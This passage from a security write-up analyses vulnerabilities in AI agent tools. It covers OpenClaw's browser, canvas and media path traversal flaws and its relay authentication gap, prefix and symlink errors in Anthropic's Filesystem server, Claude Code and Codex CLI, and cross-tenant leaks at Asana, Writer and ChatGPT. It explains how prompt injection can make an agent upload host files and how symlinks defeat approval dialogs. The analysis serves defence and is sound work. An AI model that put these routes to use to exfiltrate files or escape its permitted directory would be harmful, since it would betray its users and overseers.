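OpenClaw describes `dmScope` as "a messaging-context boundary, not a host-admin boundary". It prevents accidental disclosure among people who trust each other, such as a family with one assistant. That limited purpose is defensible, but the default, which puts different senders in the same conversation, is harder to defend. On most channels the owner has to approve each new sender, so OpenClaw could offer to separate the sessions when the owner approves a second person. At present the owner has to read the documentation or run the audit to learn that the two share a conversation.

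## Browser and canvas tools that read or wrote host files

Besides session tools, OpenClaw's gateway can run browser actions on the host, including one that attaches a file to a web form, such as a CV to a job application. Before version 2026.2.14, released in February 2026, this action accepted the path of any file the gateway could read (CVE-2026-26329). OpenClaw's developers fixed similar flaws in three other places between mid-February and late March.

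### From a path to a web page

In an ordinary browser, a web page can read a file from the user's disk only if the user picks that file in a dialog, so the dialog also serves as a permission check. OpenClaw bypasses the dialog because it controls the browser through Playwright, a browser automation library that can attach a file to a page's upload field if it has the path.

The model chose the file path in the tool call, based on whatever text was in its input, but the gateway had the authority to read the file. According to OSV's *OpenClaw has a path traversal in browser upload allows local file read* (2026), the gateway passed the path to Playwright without restricting it to a safe directory, and Playwright read the file from the gateway host's disk. This made the upload action a confused deputy. Removing the agent's file tools or running its commands in a container would not have helped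 as long as the agent could still use the host's browser tool.

Scripts on a page can read an attached file before anyone submits the form and send its contents to whoever runs the site. The contents could also appear in a snapshot, the description or picture of a page that the browser tool returns to the model, and then enter the session's history.

OpenClaw's browser tool had another gap that exposed local files. Miggo's *GHSA-45cg-2683-gfmq* describes a navigation guard that checked where web addresses led but let through other kinds of address, including those of files on the disk. The tool would then display a local file as a page, and a snapshot would return its text. Restricting uploads does not close this gap, because no upload takes place.

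### Who could make the request

According to OSV, exploiting the upload flaw required access to the gateway's web interface, a valid token or password, and a session in which the browser tool was enabled and permitted. In common default setups, the gateway accepts connections only from its own machine, and the setup wizard creates a token even for those. The advisory therefore stresses that this was not a "drive-by" issue, meaning one that can be exploited just by getting a user to visit a malicious website.

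An agent with the browser tool meets all of these conditions during normal work, as would a person with a stolen token. The agent can reach the gateway, the gateway accepts its calls, and the operator has permitted the tool. An outsider who gets the agent to follow a prompt injection therefore needs no token. A single website could deliver the instruction and collect the file, because the page with the hostile text can also contain the upload field.

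OSV's *OpenClaw Canvas Path Traversal Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) names prompt injection as the primary attack scenario and notes that agents hold the gateway token. The upload advisory covers a very similar flaw but doesn't mention prompt injection.

For an attack to work, the model still has to follow the hostile text, and OpenClaw's developers have tried to make that less likely. The release notes for version 2026.2.12 list a change that treats browser content as untrusted by default and wraps snapshots accordingly. Like the labels on messages between sessions, the wrapping does not limit what the model can put in a tool call.

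### Three more unchecked paths

| Advisory published | Flaw | Operation | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 February 2026 | Trace and download output paths (CVE-2026-28462) | Write | 2026.2.13 keeps output in OpenClaw's temporary directories |
| 18 February 2026 | Browser upload (CVE-2026-26329) | Read | 2026.2.14 permits a single upload directory |
| 2 March 2026 | Canvas input file (CVE-2026-3689) | Read | 2026.2.21 corrects the missing path check |
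| 26 March 2026 | Media parsing (CVE-2026-32846) | Read | 2026.3.28 corrects an incomplete path check |

The browser tool can save downloaded files and traces, which are recordings of what the browser did, and the caller could supply the output path for both. GCVE's *OpenClaw has a path traversal in browser trace/download output paths* (2026) reports that the gateway did not consistently keep these files in its temporary directories. A flaw of this kind can overwrite an existing file or put a new one where other software will later trust it, though it doesn't directly disclose anything. Downloads are more worrying than traces because a website supplies their contents. The possible damage depended on where the gateway process had permission to write.

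The developers merged this repair on 13 February. It covered three output addresses in the browser control interface, but the upload action in the same interface remained unfixed until the next version.

The canvas tool sends content for display on a connected device, which OpenClaw calls a node. The caller can include the content in the call or name a file that contains it. When given a file name, the gateway trimmed the spaces around it and read the file without resolving the path, checking it against a list of permitted directories, or requiring the expected file type. The tool returned only a confirmation, so the model never saw the contents. An attacker therefore also needed access to a node that received them, which makes this flaw somewhat harder to exploit than the upload flaw.

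OpenClaw's media parsing can attach files without a tool call. It scans an agent's reply for references to images and other media, then attaches those files to the message it sends. Before version 2026.1.30, the function that validated these references accepted any path on the system, according to the security company Mondoo's entry *CVE-2026-25475*. An agent could therefore send any readable file to the chat by mentioning it in a particular format, even if the operator had denied the agent every file and browser tool. OSV's *OpenClaw < 2026.3.28 Media Parsing Path Traversal to Arbitrary File Read* (2026) traces a flaw that remained after the first fix to incomplete validation in the same function and a related one, including an exception for bare file names.

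The published severity scores for these flaws depend heavily on whether the attacker is assumed to need any privileges beforehand. VulnCheck rates the media parsing flaw 8.7 and GitHub rates it 7.1, and the two ratings differ only on that component. Prompt injection makes the question hard to answer because the person who writes the hostile text has no account on the gateway, but the agent that acts on it does. For a personal agent that reads web pages and email all day, the higher score seems closer to the actual risk.

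The ratings for the write flaw are less informative. VulnCheck's *Path Traversal in Trace and Download Output Paths* also gives it 8.7, but that score assumes a serious loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, as if the flaw let an attacker read files rather than write them. OSV's *CVE-2026-28462* (2026) gives it 9.1, based on a serious loss of integrity and no loss of confidentiality.

### One upload directory

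Since version 2026.2.14, the upload action has accepted only files in one of OpenClaw's temporary directories, and it rejects any path that leads outside that directory. To upload a CV, for example, an agent must first get a copy into the directory using its own file permissions. A confined agent can therefore upload only files that it or someone else was able to put there, even though the gateway can read much more of the disk.

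An unsandboxed agent can still copy almost anything into the upload directory. The fix also uses a single upload directory for the whole installation, so it presumably doesn't stop one session from uploading a file that another session left there.

The breadth of the permitted directory matters a great deal. OSV's *Arbitrary File Read via Improper Temporary Path Validation in Sandbox* (2026) describes how OpenClaw accepted any path under the host's temporary directory, where many unrelated programs keep files, for media in sandboxed sessions. Version 2026.2.24 fixed this.

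A rule can also be too narrow, and an operator who keeps running into refusals may well switch the check off. OpenClaw's image tool had been rejecting images in the agent's own workspace, where an agent would normally save them. According to its notes, version 2026.2.14 therefore permits the workspace and sandbox directories by default, so that agents can deliver such files without "unsafe global path bypasses".

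### One function that opens files

A directory rule must apply wherever code opens a file for a caller. As with the ACP spawn check, developers can put the rule in one shared function, which here both checks the path and opens the file.

OpenClaw's extension for Feishu, a workplace messaging app, treated media addresses in tool calls as local paths and read the files itself. According to OSV's *GHSA-8jpq-5h99-ff5r* (2026), the developers fixed this by removing the direct reads and loading media through shared functions that enforce the permitted directories. Any later fix to those functions will also apply to the Feishu extension.

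The canvas tool used the shared function for only some of its files. The changelog in OpenClaw's *docs: reorder 2026.2.13 changelog by user interest* lists a change that made the gateway serve the canvas's display files through a function that opens files only within a given directory. Until version 2026.2.21, the tool opened the canvas input file with an ordinary read.

Later flaws follow the same pattern:

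- Until version 2026.3.24, a check on media paths missed those that arrived under certain argument names. OSV's *Sandbox Media Root Bypass via Unnormalized mediaUrl and fileUrl Parameters* (2026) reports that sandboxed agents could read files from other agents' workspaces as a result.
- Until version 2026.4.15, the code that embeds audio in web chat did not call the check that other media code used. The effect was limited to files with an audio-like extension and below a size cap. GitHub describes prompt injection here as a delivery mechanism and the missing check as the actual failure of the boundary.
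- A missing check on media paths in tool results affected only versions from 2026.4.7 up to the same repair, according to OSV's *Arbitrary File Read via Unvalidated Tool-Result Media Paths* (2026). The developers had therefore introduced it after two months of fixing similar flaws.

Suwansathit and colleagues found a dominant pattern in the advisories they classified. OpenClaw enforced trust separately at each point where code performed an operation, without a unified policy boundary. They argue that fixing one layer does little against attacks that combine several.

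A mistake in a shared function affects every tool that uses it, though one repair also fixes them all. Developers may also add ways to bypass it. Before OpenClaw 2026.2.14, code that called the shared media loader could mark a path as already validated, and an operator could list the root of the disk as a permitted directory. The loader now refuses the root, and a caller that marks a path as validated must also supply its own function for reading the file.

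The bigger problem is that new code may not call the function, as happened with the web chat audio. Developers can reduce this risk with an automatic test that rejects any direct file read in tool code. Running the browser tool in a process that cannot read the rest of the disk would be even safer, because a forgotten check would then expose little.

The shared check must also be correct. OpenClaw's fix for traces and downloads checked paths but missed some symbolic links. Before version 2026.2.25, those links could still direct output outside the temporary directory, according to GitLab's *Duplicate Advisory* (2026).

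### Cookies and logins

A browser tool can expose logins as well as files. After a user logs in, a website stores a session cookie in the browser and later accepts it in place of the password. ZeroPath's *Malicious Websites Can Exploit Openclaw (aka Clawdbot) To Steal Credentials* points out that stolen session cookies are especially valuable because they work without two-factor authentication. An agent that controls its owner's everyday browser can in effect act as the owner on every site where the owner is logged in.

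Browsers keep separate sets of logins in profiles, each with its own data directory. OpenClaw's *Browser profiles* describes three that agents can use:

| Profile | Logins available | Approval by someone at the computer |
|---|---|---|
| `openclaw` (default) | Those made in the agent's own browser | Not needed |
| `user` | The owner's | Chrome asks when OpenClaw first connects |
| `chrome` | The owner's | Chrome doesn't ask |

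The `chrome` profile works through a browser extension. It is meant for owners who need to message their agent from a phone while nobody is at the computer. Supporting this use removes the only point where a person would have to agree to the connection.

OpenClaw's default browser profile keeps the agent's browsing separate from its owner's, but sessions that use the profile share its cookies. If one session logs in to an online shop, a later session can be logged in there too. OpenClaw closes tabs that a session has left idle, but this does not log the session out of the shop.

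Operators can define more profiles, such as one for work accounts. According to OpenClaw's *Profiles (multi-browser)*, each managed profile has its own data directory and control port. This separation prevents accidental mixing, but the caller names the profile in its request, so an agent can still ask for a different one unless code blocks it.

For browsers on another machine, OpenClaw lets the operator list the profiles that requests may use. OpenClaw's browser documentation describes this list as a least-privilege boundary. When the list is set, requests can reach only the listed profiles and cannot create or delete profiles. The list is empty by default, which leaves every configured profile reachable.

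### Authenticated control connections

Programs usually control Chrome through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, which developers also use to debug web pages. A program connected this way can read cookies and run scripts in open tabs. It can therefore use every login in that browser profile, even if the operator has carefully separated the profile from others.

OpenClaw's Browser Relay passed these control messages between OpenClaw and its Chrome extension. From version 2026.1.20 until 2026.2.1, it accepted any connection from the same machine without requiring a token. This was unsafe because scripts from every website the user visits also run on that machine, inside the browser. GCVE's *OpenClaw's Browser Relay /cdp websocket is missing auth* (2026) explains that a website could connect to the relay, read cookies from other tabs and run scripts in those tabs.

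Unlike the upload flaw, CVE-2026-28458 was a drive-by issue. The user had to have the extension active and visit a malicious site, but the attacker needed neither a token nor an agent that followed instructions.

After the repair, the relay requires a secret that is different for each installation. It rejects connections if the Origin header, which the browser uses to identify the page that opened the connection, names anything other than a Chrome extension. It also refuses control connections unless OpenClaw's own extension is connected.

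The developers had secured one of the relay's entry points, but up to version 2026.2.17 the one that the extension connects to still accepted connections without a token. According to OSV's *OpenClaw has auth inconsistency on local Browser Extension Relay /extension endpoint* (2026), only a program already running on the same machine could exploit this, and the severity score is a modest 5.1. Version 2026.2.19 requires the gateway token at both entry points and keeps the checks on machine and origin as additional protection, "not as authentication".

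This kind of token keeps websites and unrelated programs away from the browser, but it does not separate two agents on one gateway, because the gateway connects to the browser for both. Isolating the agents still requires separate profiles and a rule about which agent may use each profile.

OpenClaw now creates a temporary token at startup if browser control is on and the operator has configured no shared secret. It doesn't create one if the operator has set the gateway's authentication mode to `none` or to a mode that relies on a proxy to identify users. The browser's local control interface doesn't accept identification from a proxy, so operators who use a proxy mode have to configure a token or password for the interface themselves.

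## File paths that left the permitted directory

Most of the path flaws in OpenClaw's browser and canvas tools came from missing checks. A program that checks every path can still allow one outside the permitted directory, because it is easy to misjudge whether a path lies inside a directory. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found this kind of error in an Anthropic file server, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and OpenClaw.

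### How a program decides what lies inside

To find `/srv/work/report.txt`, the operating system starts at the root of the disk, looks up `srv`, then `work` inside it, then `report.txt`. Each of these names is called a component. The component `..` refers to the parent directory, and a symbolic link redirects the lookup to its target.

Many paths can lead to the same file. Resolving a path means converting it to an absolute path with no symbolic links and no `.` or `..` components, called the real or canonical path.

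Suppose an agent may use only the directory `/srv/work`. A requested file is inside that directory if the components of the file's real path begin with those of the directory's real path, (srv, work). For example, `/srv/work/report.txt` is inside because its components are (srv, work, report.txt).

A program can break this rule in four ways. It can compare paths character by character instead of component by component, compare them before resolving `..`, fail to account for a link, or compare correctly and then open a different file.

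### A neighbouring directory with the same beginning

The simplest test, whether the path's text starts with `/srv/work`, also accepts `/srv/work-old/report.txt`, which is in a separate directory next to the permitted one.

Anthropic's Filesystem server used this test. It is a reference MCP server, meant as a working example for other developers, and it lets applications such as Claude Desktop list, read and write files in directories the user has permitted. As Elad Beber, a researcher at the security company Cymulate, explains in *EscapeRoute*, the server also gave access to any neighbouring directory whose name began with the name of a permitted one. Beber found and reported the flaw on 30 March 2025, and Anthropic released a fix on 1 July. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) lists versions before 0.6.3 and 2025.7.1 as affected and advises users to install 2025.7.1.

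The flaw, CVE-2025-53110, has a score of 7.3. It allowed access only to directories with matching names, but people often give such names to backups and older copies. Beber could also create a new neighbouring directory, because the same faulty test applied to creating directories.

Beber says in *InversePrompt* that he then looked for the same mistakes in Claude Code because Anthropic had developed both programs. Claude Code works in the directory where the user starts it and asks for permission before opening files elsewhere. It used the same prefix test to decide whether to ask, so it could read files in a neighbouring directory without asking. Version 0.2.111 fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-54794.

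According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), an attacker had to have or create a directory with a suitable name and get hostile text into the model's input. Most users got the fix through automatic updates, and Anthropic has since forced everyone off versions before 1.0.24. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a score of 7.7 on the current version of the severity scale and 9.1 on the previous one. The higher score assumes a serious loss of integrity, but Beber mainly describes reading files, so 7.7 seems more accurate.

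Ordinary testing can easily miss the flaw in a prefix test. A developer will probably try one path inside the directory and one elsewhere, such as a system file, and the prefix test gives the right answer for both. It fails only on a neighbouring directory whose name starts with the permitted directory's name. Comparing whole path components fixes this, as does adding a slash to the end of the permitted path before comparing, because `/srv/work-old/` doesn't start with `/srv/work/`.

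### Parent directories inside the path

The path `/srv/work/../private/keys.txt` leads out of `/srv/work` and into `/srv/private`. If a program checks the path as written and leaves the operating system to resolve the double dots later, even a comparison of whole components will wrongly place the file inside `/srv/work`, because the first two components are `srv` and `work`. To catch this, the program has to resolve the dots before it checks the path.

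Both Anthropic programs correctly turned each requested path into an absolute path without double dots before applying the prefix test. Programs that receive paths over the web must also decode each path before checking it, because a web address can encode the dots as other characters.

Suppose `/srv/work/latest` is a symbolic link to `/srv/archive/2026`, and a request names `/srv/work/latest/../notes.txt`. A function that only edits the text removes `latest/..` and produces `/srv/work/notes.txt`. Linux instead follows the link first and then goes up one level, to `/srv/archive/notes.txt`. A program that checks the edited path and then opens the original has therefore checked the wrong file.

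### Links that point out of the directory

If `/srv/work/notes` is a link to `/srv/private/notes.txt`, a program can find this out only by resolving the path on the actual disk.

The Filesystem server did resolve links, but a mistake in its error handling undid the check (CVE-2025-53109). For a path like `/srv/work/notes`, the server found that the real path lay outside the permitted directory and correctly raised an error. But a request to create a file also raised an error, because a file that doesn't exist yet has no real path. For new files, the server was supposed to check the directory that would contain them.

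One error handler responded to both cases in the same way. After the link check refused `/srv/work/notes`, the handler treated the path as a new file, found that `/srv/work` was permitted, and approved the request. The server then opened the path and followed the link.

Handling only the "no such file" error this way would close most of the gap. But a link whose target doesn't exist yet produces the same error, and writing through it creates a file outside the directory. A program that creates files should therefore also refuse to follow a link in the last component of the path.

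The fix was released on the same day as the fix for the prefix flaw. GCVE (2025) lists 0.6.4 as the first safe version in the older numbering, while GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) lists 0.6.3. Both also list 2025.7.1.

The link flaw gave access to every file that the server's user could read or write. Beber showed that this access was enough to make macOS run a program of his choice at the user's next login. Taking over the whole machine would have required the server to be running with administrator rights. In his demonstration, someone with an account with fewer rights on the same machine placed the link. An attacker doesn't always need such an account, because a Git repository can contain symbolic links, and a user may download such a repository into the workspace.

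During the tests, Claude opened a directory, then compared it with the server's list of permitted directories and remarked that this access might be a "security vulnerability".

OpenClaw's gateway had a similar flaw in the functions that read and write an agent's standing files. These functions accepted only certain file names, such as `AGENTS.md`, but a file with a permitted name could be a link to a location outside the workspace. OSV's *GHSA-fgvx-58p6-gjwc* (2026) gives the flaw, CVE-2026-32013, a score of 9.3. Averlon's *GHSA-fgvx-58p6-gjwc* lists versions up to 2026.2.24 as affected and 2026.2.25 as fixed.

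Links can also mislead a person who approves file operations. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, displayed a proposed change under the link's path, the news site Forkast reported in July 2026. When the user clicked Accept, Cursor wrote to the link's target. Google's Antigravity also showed the link's path in its permission dialog. Cursor fixed the problem in version 3.0, Google fixed it in Antigravity 1.19.6, and Amazon Web Services fixed it in its assistant, Amazon Q. The vendors Augment and Windsurf had not released a fix five months after the first disclosure.

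Anthropic disputed that the issue was a vulnerability in Claude Code. Beber had also found the link problem in Claude Code in 2025 and says it fell outside the program's scope. Whether or not it counts as a vulnerability, a user can't give meaningful approval when the dialog shows one file and the tool writes to another.

Claude Code has an advisory for a related case. According to Vulners' *GHSA-VP62-R36R-9XQP Claude Code*, a process inside the sandbox could create a link to a location outside the workspace, and Claude Code's unsandboxed process followed the link when it later wrote to that path.

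### A path that changes between check and use

A path that passes a check can change before the program uses it. Suppose a program resolves `/srv/work/report.txt`, finds that it lies inside the permitted directory, and then opens it by name. The operating system looks up the name again when it opens the file. If another process has meanwhile replaced `report.txt` or one of its parent directories with a link, the program may open a file outside the permitted directory. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

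The interval may be well under a millisecond, but an attacker can try many times. Such a swap is also easier to arrange with an agent than with most programs, because an agent often has a shell tool that runs commands in the same workspace the file tool is checking. The Filesystem server had this gap because its validation function returned the approved path as text for other code to open later, though Beber doesn't report an attack that used it.

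OpenClaw's developers addressed the gap while repairing an ordinary link flaw. The gateway can load an agent's avatar, a small picture, from a file in the workspace. As OSV's *GHSA-9mph-4f7v-fmvh* (2026) explains, the gateway followed links out of the workspace and included the contents of the target file in its response. The flaw appeared in version 2026.1.21 and remained until 2026.2.21-2. CVELogic's *OpenClaw has agent avatar symlink traversal in gateway session metadata* describes the repair planned for version 2026.2.22, which has three parts:

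- The gateway resolves the workspace and the avatar's path and compares them.
- It opens the file with the option `O_NOFOLLOW`, where the system offers it, so that the operating system refuses a link.
- It compares the file's identity before and after opening.

The last part relies on the inode number that the file system assigns to each file. Together with the device number, it identifies the file regardless of its name. If another process swaps in a different file after the gateway has recorded both numbers, the new file's numbers won't match the recorded ones, and the gateway rejects it.

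Neither safeguard is complete. `O_NOFOLLOW` applies only to the last component of a path, so it doesn't block a link that replaces a directory earlier in the path. The identity comparison detects such a link only if the swap happens after the program records the first set of numbers.

### When the caller chooses the boundary

A path check also depends on which directory it is set to protect. In Codex CLI and in OpenClaw's gateway, the request itself could supply that directory.

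Codex CLI is OpenAI's coding agent for the command line. Its sandbox lets commands write only within a directory called the writable root. The model also chooses a working directory for commands, for example to run tests in a subdirectory. Codex versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could use that working directory as the writable root, which let the model set the boundary that the sandbox enforced. If a user had started a session in `/srv/work` and the model chose `/srv/private` as the working directory, commands could write in `/srv/private`.

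Tzanko Matev of Codetracer reported the flaw, CVE-2025-59532, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025). NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail* gives the flaw a score of 8.6 and notes that the sandbox still blocked network access. A command could therefore change files outside the workspace but could not send their contents over the network. Even without an attacker, a model that picked the wrong directory would have moved the boundary. Since version 0.39.0, Codex has based the boundary on the directory where the user started the session, and it resolves and validates that directory.

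OpenClaw's gateway accepts calls that start an agent run. Until version 2026.3.11, such a call could specify a workspace directory and the session that had supposedly started the run. The gateway accepted both values even if they conflicted with the agent's configured workspace. The gateway's own code presumably needs these fields when it starts a subagent, but the gateway should not have accepted them from outside callers.

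CVE-2026-33573, a flaw in OpenClaw's gateway, let a caller run the agent's normal file and command tools from any directory that the gateway process could access. The caller needed a login with write permission but did not have to be the gateway's owner. The repaired gateway enforces the configured workspace regardless of what the caller supplies, according to *PT-2026-27285 · Npm · Openclaw* from the security company Positive Technologies. NVD's *CVE-2026-33573 Detail* (2026) lists a score of 8.7 from VulnCheck, whose advisory, *OpenClaw < 2026.3.11*, credits a researcher known as tdjackey.

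The flaw mattered mainly on gateways with several operators, which OpenClaw's developers support only when the operators trust each other. The Codex flaw could affect someone working alone, because in Codex the model supplied the value.

Anyone who searches vulnerability databases for path traversal may miss both flaws, because NVD lists the Codex flaw under improper input validation and the OpenClaw flaw under exposure of a resource to the wrong sphere. A search for code that compares paths incorrectly could also miss them, since code can compare paths correctly but use the wrong directory.

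### A sound check, in order

**The program takes the permitted directory from a setting that only the user or operator can change.** It resolves this directory once and keeps it open as a directory handle, a reference to the directory itself that stays valid even if someone renames it. A request can still name a working directory, but the program checks it like any other path. This prevents the Codex and OpenClaw gateway flaws, but it doesn't protect against misleading file paths.

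The program has to resolve the root as well as the requested path. On macOS, for example, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`, so a program that compares resolved paths with the unresolved root `/tmp` would refuse every file in that directory.

The program resolves the requested path by following double dots and links the same way the operating system does. For a new file, it resolves the directory that will contain the file. If resolution fails for any reason other than a missing file, the program refuses the request. Resolution shows where the path leads, but the result can be out of date a moment later.

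The resolved path must begin with all the whole components of the resolved root. This excludes `/srv/work-old` when the root is `/srv/work`. The result is correct only for the disk as it was during the check, but many programs then open the file by name.

A program can open the file relative to the directory handle with `openat2`, a system call (a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system) available in Linux since version 5.6. The program passes it the handle, a path relative to that directory, and the option `RESOLVE_BENEATH`. According to the Linux manual page *openat2(2)*, the call fails if any component of the lookup is not a descendant of the directory. The kernel checks the path while opening the file, so another process cannot swap in a link that leads outside the directory between the check and the opening.

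If the kernel can't verify that a ".." in a path stayed within the permitted directory, perhaps because another process was moving directories at the time, it returns an error and the program can try again.

`RESOLVE_BENEATH` also rejects some harmless links, because it rejects every link with an absolute target. A link from `/srv/work/latest` to `/srv/work/2026` fails, but one with the relative target `2026` works. A related option, `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT`, treats the permitted directory as the root of the disk, so the absolute link would lead to `/srv/work/srv/work/2026`, which probably doesn't exist. A third option, `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS`, rejects all symbolic links, but the manual page warns that users rely on them widely.

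Linux also has magic links, which resemble symbolic links and are found mostly in the system directory `/proc`. In a container, a magic link may refer to something outside the container. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` currently blocks magic links, but the manual page recommends that programs also set `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` because this behaviour may change.

This last step takes more work than the others. The standard C library on most Linux systems has no function for `openat2`, so programs have to use a general mechanism for system calls. A patch letter for `openat2` on the Linaro mailing list links to two libraries for safe path handling, libpathrs and filepath-securejoin, which are a better choice for most developers than writing their own code. FreeBSD 13 has an equivalent option, which replaced an earlier one that was insecure because of a bug. On other systems, a program can open the path one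 component at a time, each relative to the handle of the directory before it, and refuse any links.

`openat2` only opens files, but agents also delete and rename them. For those operations, a program can use `openat2` to open the directory that contains the file and then act relative to that directory's handle.

The earlier path resolution and comparison are still useful when the kernel enforces containment. They let the program show the real path in an approval dialog and tell the model clearly why it refused a request. They also help the program choose which handle to use when an agent has several permitted directories.

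The four tests treat the examples like this:

| Requested file | Text prefix | Components, unresolved | Components, resolved | `RESOLVE_BENEATH` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/srv/work/report.txt` | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| `/srv/work-old/report.txt` | Accepted | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| `/srv/work/../private/keys.txt` | Accepted | Accepted | Refused | Refused |
| Symbolic link in `/srv/work` to a file in `/srv/private` | Accepted | Accepted | Refused | Refused |
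| `/srv/work/report.txt`, replaced by such a link after the check | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |
| Hard link in `/srv/work` to a file in `/srv/private` | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| File in `/srv/private`, mounted at `/srv/work/shared` | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

### Hard links and mounted directories

A hard link is a second name for the same file. Unlike a symbolic link, it contains no target path, and the two names have equal status. If `/srv/work/a` and `/srv/private/keys.txt` are hard links to one file, resolving `/srv/work/a` gives `/srv/work/a`, and every path check correctly finds that this name is inside the permitted directory.

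An agent confined to `/srv/work` can't normally create such a link, because it would first have to reach the file outside, so someone or something with wider access must have made it. Hard links also can't cross between file systems, so an operator can prevent links to outside files by giving the workspace its own file system. A program can instead open the file, check how many names it has, and refuse to use it if there is more than one. That check would also reject legitimate files, since some package managers use hard links to save disk space.

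Mounting makes the contents of one location appear at another. If an administrator mounts `/srv/private` at `/srv/work/shared`, `RESOLVE_BENEATH` treats its files as beneath the permitted directory. Creating a mount usually takes administrator rights, so most mounts are deliberate. But an administrator may mount a directory for some other purpose without realising that an agent can now read it.

`RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` makes `openat2` refuse any path that crosses a mount point. An agent can still use a workspace that Docker has mounted into a container, because the directory handle is already on that mount, but it can't reach further mounts below the workspace. The manual page suggests making the option configurable unless a program needs it for security, because such mounts are common. It seems sensible for an agent's file tool to refuse them by default and let the operator list exceptions.

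None of these checks apply to shell commands, which open files without going through the agent's file tool. An operating-system sandbox is needed to limit what commands can reach, and it is also a second barrier when a path check wrongly allows a path.

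## Hosted agents that exposed one customer's data to another

OpenClaw's developers tell people who don't trust each other to run separate gateways. A company that sells a hosted agent service can rarely afford a separate installation for every customer, so its customers, called tenants, usually share servers, databases and caches. The service's code has to keep their data apart on every request. Asana in June 2025 and Writer in July 2026 had to fix flaws that could expose one tenant's data to another.

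### Asana's MCP server

Asana makes software that teams use to plan projects and assign tasks. On 1 May 2025, it launched an MCP server that lets people query and change their Asana data from AI applications. Asana's developer documentation gives example requests such as "Find all my incomplete tasks due this week".

The server could return another organisation's data. Asana identified the flaw on 4 June. The security company UpGuard, which quotes Asana's notice to customers, thinks the flaw was probably part of the first release, in which case it went unnoticed for almost five weeks. According to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), no outside hack was involved, and Asana estimated that the incident affected about 1,000 customers. The exposed data could include task details, project metadata, team information, comments and uploaded files.

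Asana says it took the server down as soon as it discovered the flaw, then fixed the code. Jessica Lyons of The Register reports that the server was offline from 5 to 17 June. Asana notified customers on 16 June, twelve days after the discovery. By then, people could have pasted another company's data into reports or saved it in their AI applications' chat histories without knowing where it came from.

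Mashable's *Asana bug in AI feature may have exposed data to other users* (2025) reports that Asana asked companies to check their MCP logs and AI-generated text, and to tell Asana if they found anything that wasn't theirs. SANS's *NewsBites* (2025), a security training institute's newsletter, gave similar advice. A company could find other people's data this way, but it couldn't learn who had seen its own, because that evidence was in other companies' conversations. It depended on Asana for that, and Asana offered a form for requesting a list of the company's users whose data others might have read. Leaked data is also hard to recognise in a model's summary, because someone who reads about an unfamiliar project may well assume that the model made it up.

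Lyons notes that Asana didn't explain the coding error in its incident report, but the extent of the exposure offers some hints. Asana notified every customer with at least one user of the MCP server, and the exposed data was limited to what an MCP user had permission to see. A database query that ignored the organisation would probably have put all of Asana's customers at risk, so it seems more likely that the server treated one MCP user as another, for instance by reusing a login or a stored result. Whatever the error was, no effective check ensured that the person requesting the data belonged to the organisation that owned it.

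### Writer's agent previews

Writer is a platform where companies build and use AI agents. Someone who builds an agent can share a link to a live preview of it, which runs in a sandbox. The Hacker News' *Sandbox Security* page reports that Sand Security disclosed WriteOut, a critical flaw in these previews, on 7 July 2026, after Writer had fixed it.

*Industry Updates*, openmatter's company newsletter, explains that when a logged-in user opened a preview link, the preview service forwarded the user's session cookie into the sandbox, even if the agent's builder belonged to a different organisation. Unlike an OpenClaw session key, this cookie served as proof of identity, so anyone who obtained it could act as the user and open private chats, documents, agent configurations and stored model credentials.

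Sand Security says an outsider could take over an organisation "with nothing more than a link". The victim had to be logged in and click the link, and the attacker gained administrative control only if the victim's role included it. These conditions offer little protection, since an attacker can send the link to many employees.

All this could happen with the sandbox working as designed, because a sandbox doesn't limit what outside programs pass to the code inside. Writer's preview service ran outside the sandbox and passed the visitor's cookie in, so the builder's code didn't need to escape. Cutting off the sandbox's network access might not have helped, because a preview has to send something back to the visitor's browser, and a page in a browser can usually contact other servers.

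Writer fixed the flaw by stopping the preview service from passing the cookie on and by giving previews an isolated web origin, which keeps them separate from the main application in the visitor's browser.

### ChatGPT's reused connection

In March 2023, before ChatGPT had agents of this kind, a bug exposed some users' data to other users. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains that ChatGPT's servers cached user information and shared a pool of connections to the cache. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and an unrelated request could receive it. This usually caused an error, but if the leftover data was of the expected type, the server treated it as valid. The bug was in redis-py, an open-source library. A change to OpenAI's servers at 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March caused a spike in cancelled requests,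 which made the bug much more likely to occur. Some users saw the titles of another user's conversations. The bug may also have exposed payment-related information, such as addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window, though OpenAI believes very few people's data reached someone else. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, supplied a patch for the library, and added a check that cached data matches the requesting user.

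### Where each service failed

Let u be the account that a server recognises from a login, and r the record it is about to return. The basic rule for a shared service is to return r only if

owner(r) = tenant(u)

Within a tenant, the server must also check whether this particular user may see the record. ChatGPT's individual subscribers count as tenants here.

In Asana's case, many organisations relied on one access check, and it failed to keep their data separate. The server either didn't compare the requester's organisation with the data owner's or had the wrong value for one of them.

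ChatGPT's users shared a connection to the cache. The server requested the right record but received a different one. A check before the request would have passed because the error happened afterwards.

The shared resource in Writer's case was a credential. Writer's servers would have identified an attacker with a stolen cookie as u, so the equation would have held for every record the attacker opened, and no check on the records could have detected the problem.

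The common controls therefore help with different incidents:

| Control | Asana | Writer | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant identity from the login | Probably | No | No |
| Enforcement in the database | Possibly | No | No |
| Tenant in the cache key | Only if a cache was at fault | No | No |
| Owner check on cached data | Only if a cache was at fault | No | Yes |
| Separate origin for previews | No | Yes | No |
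| Planted marker records | Probably | If the marker is a cookie | Only with cancelled requests under load |

The entries for Asana are uncertain because the coding error is.

### Tenant identity from the login

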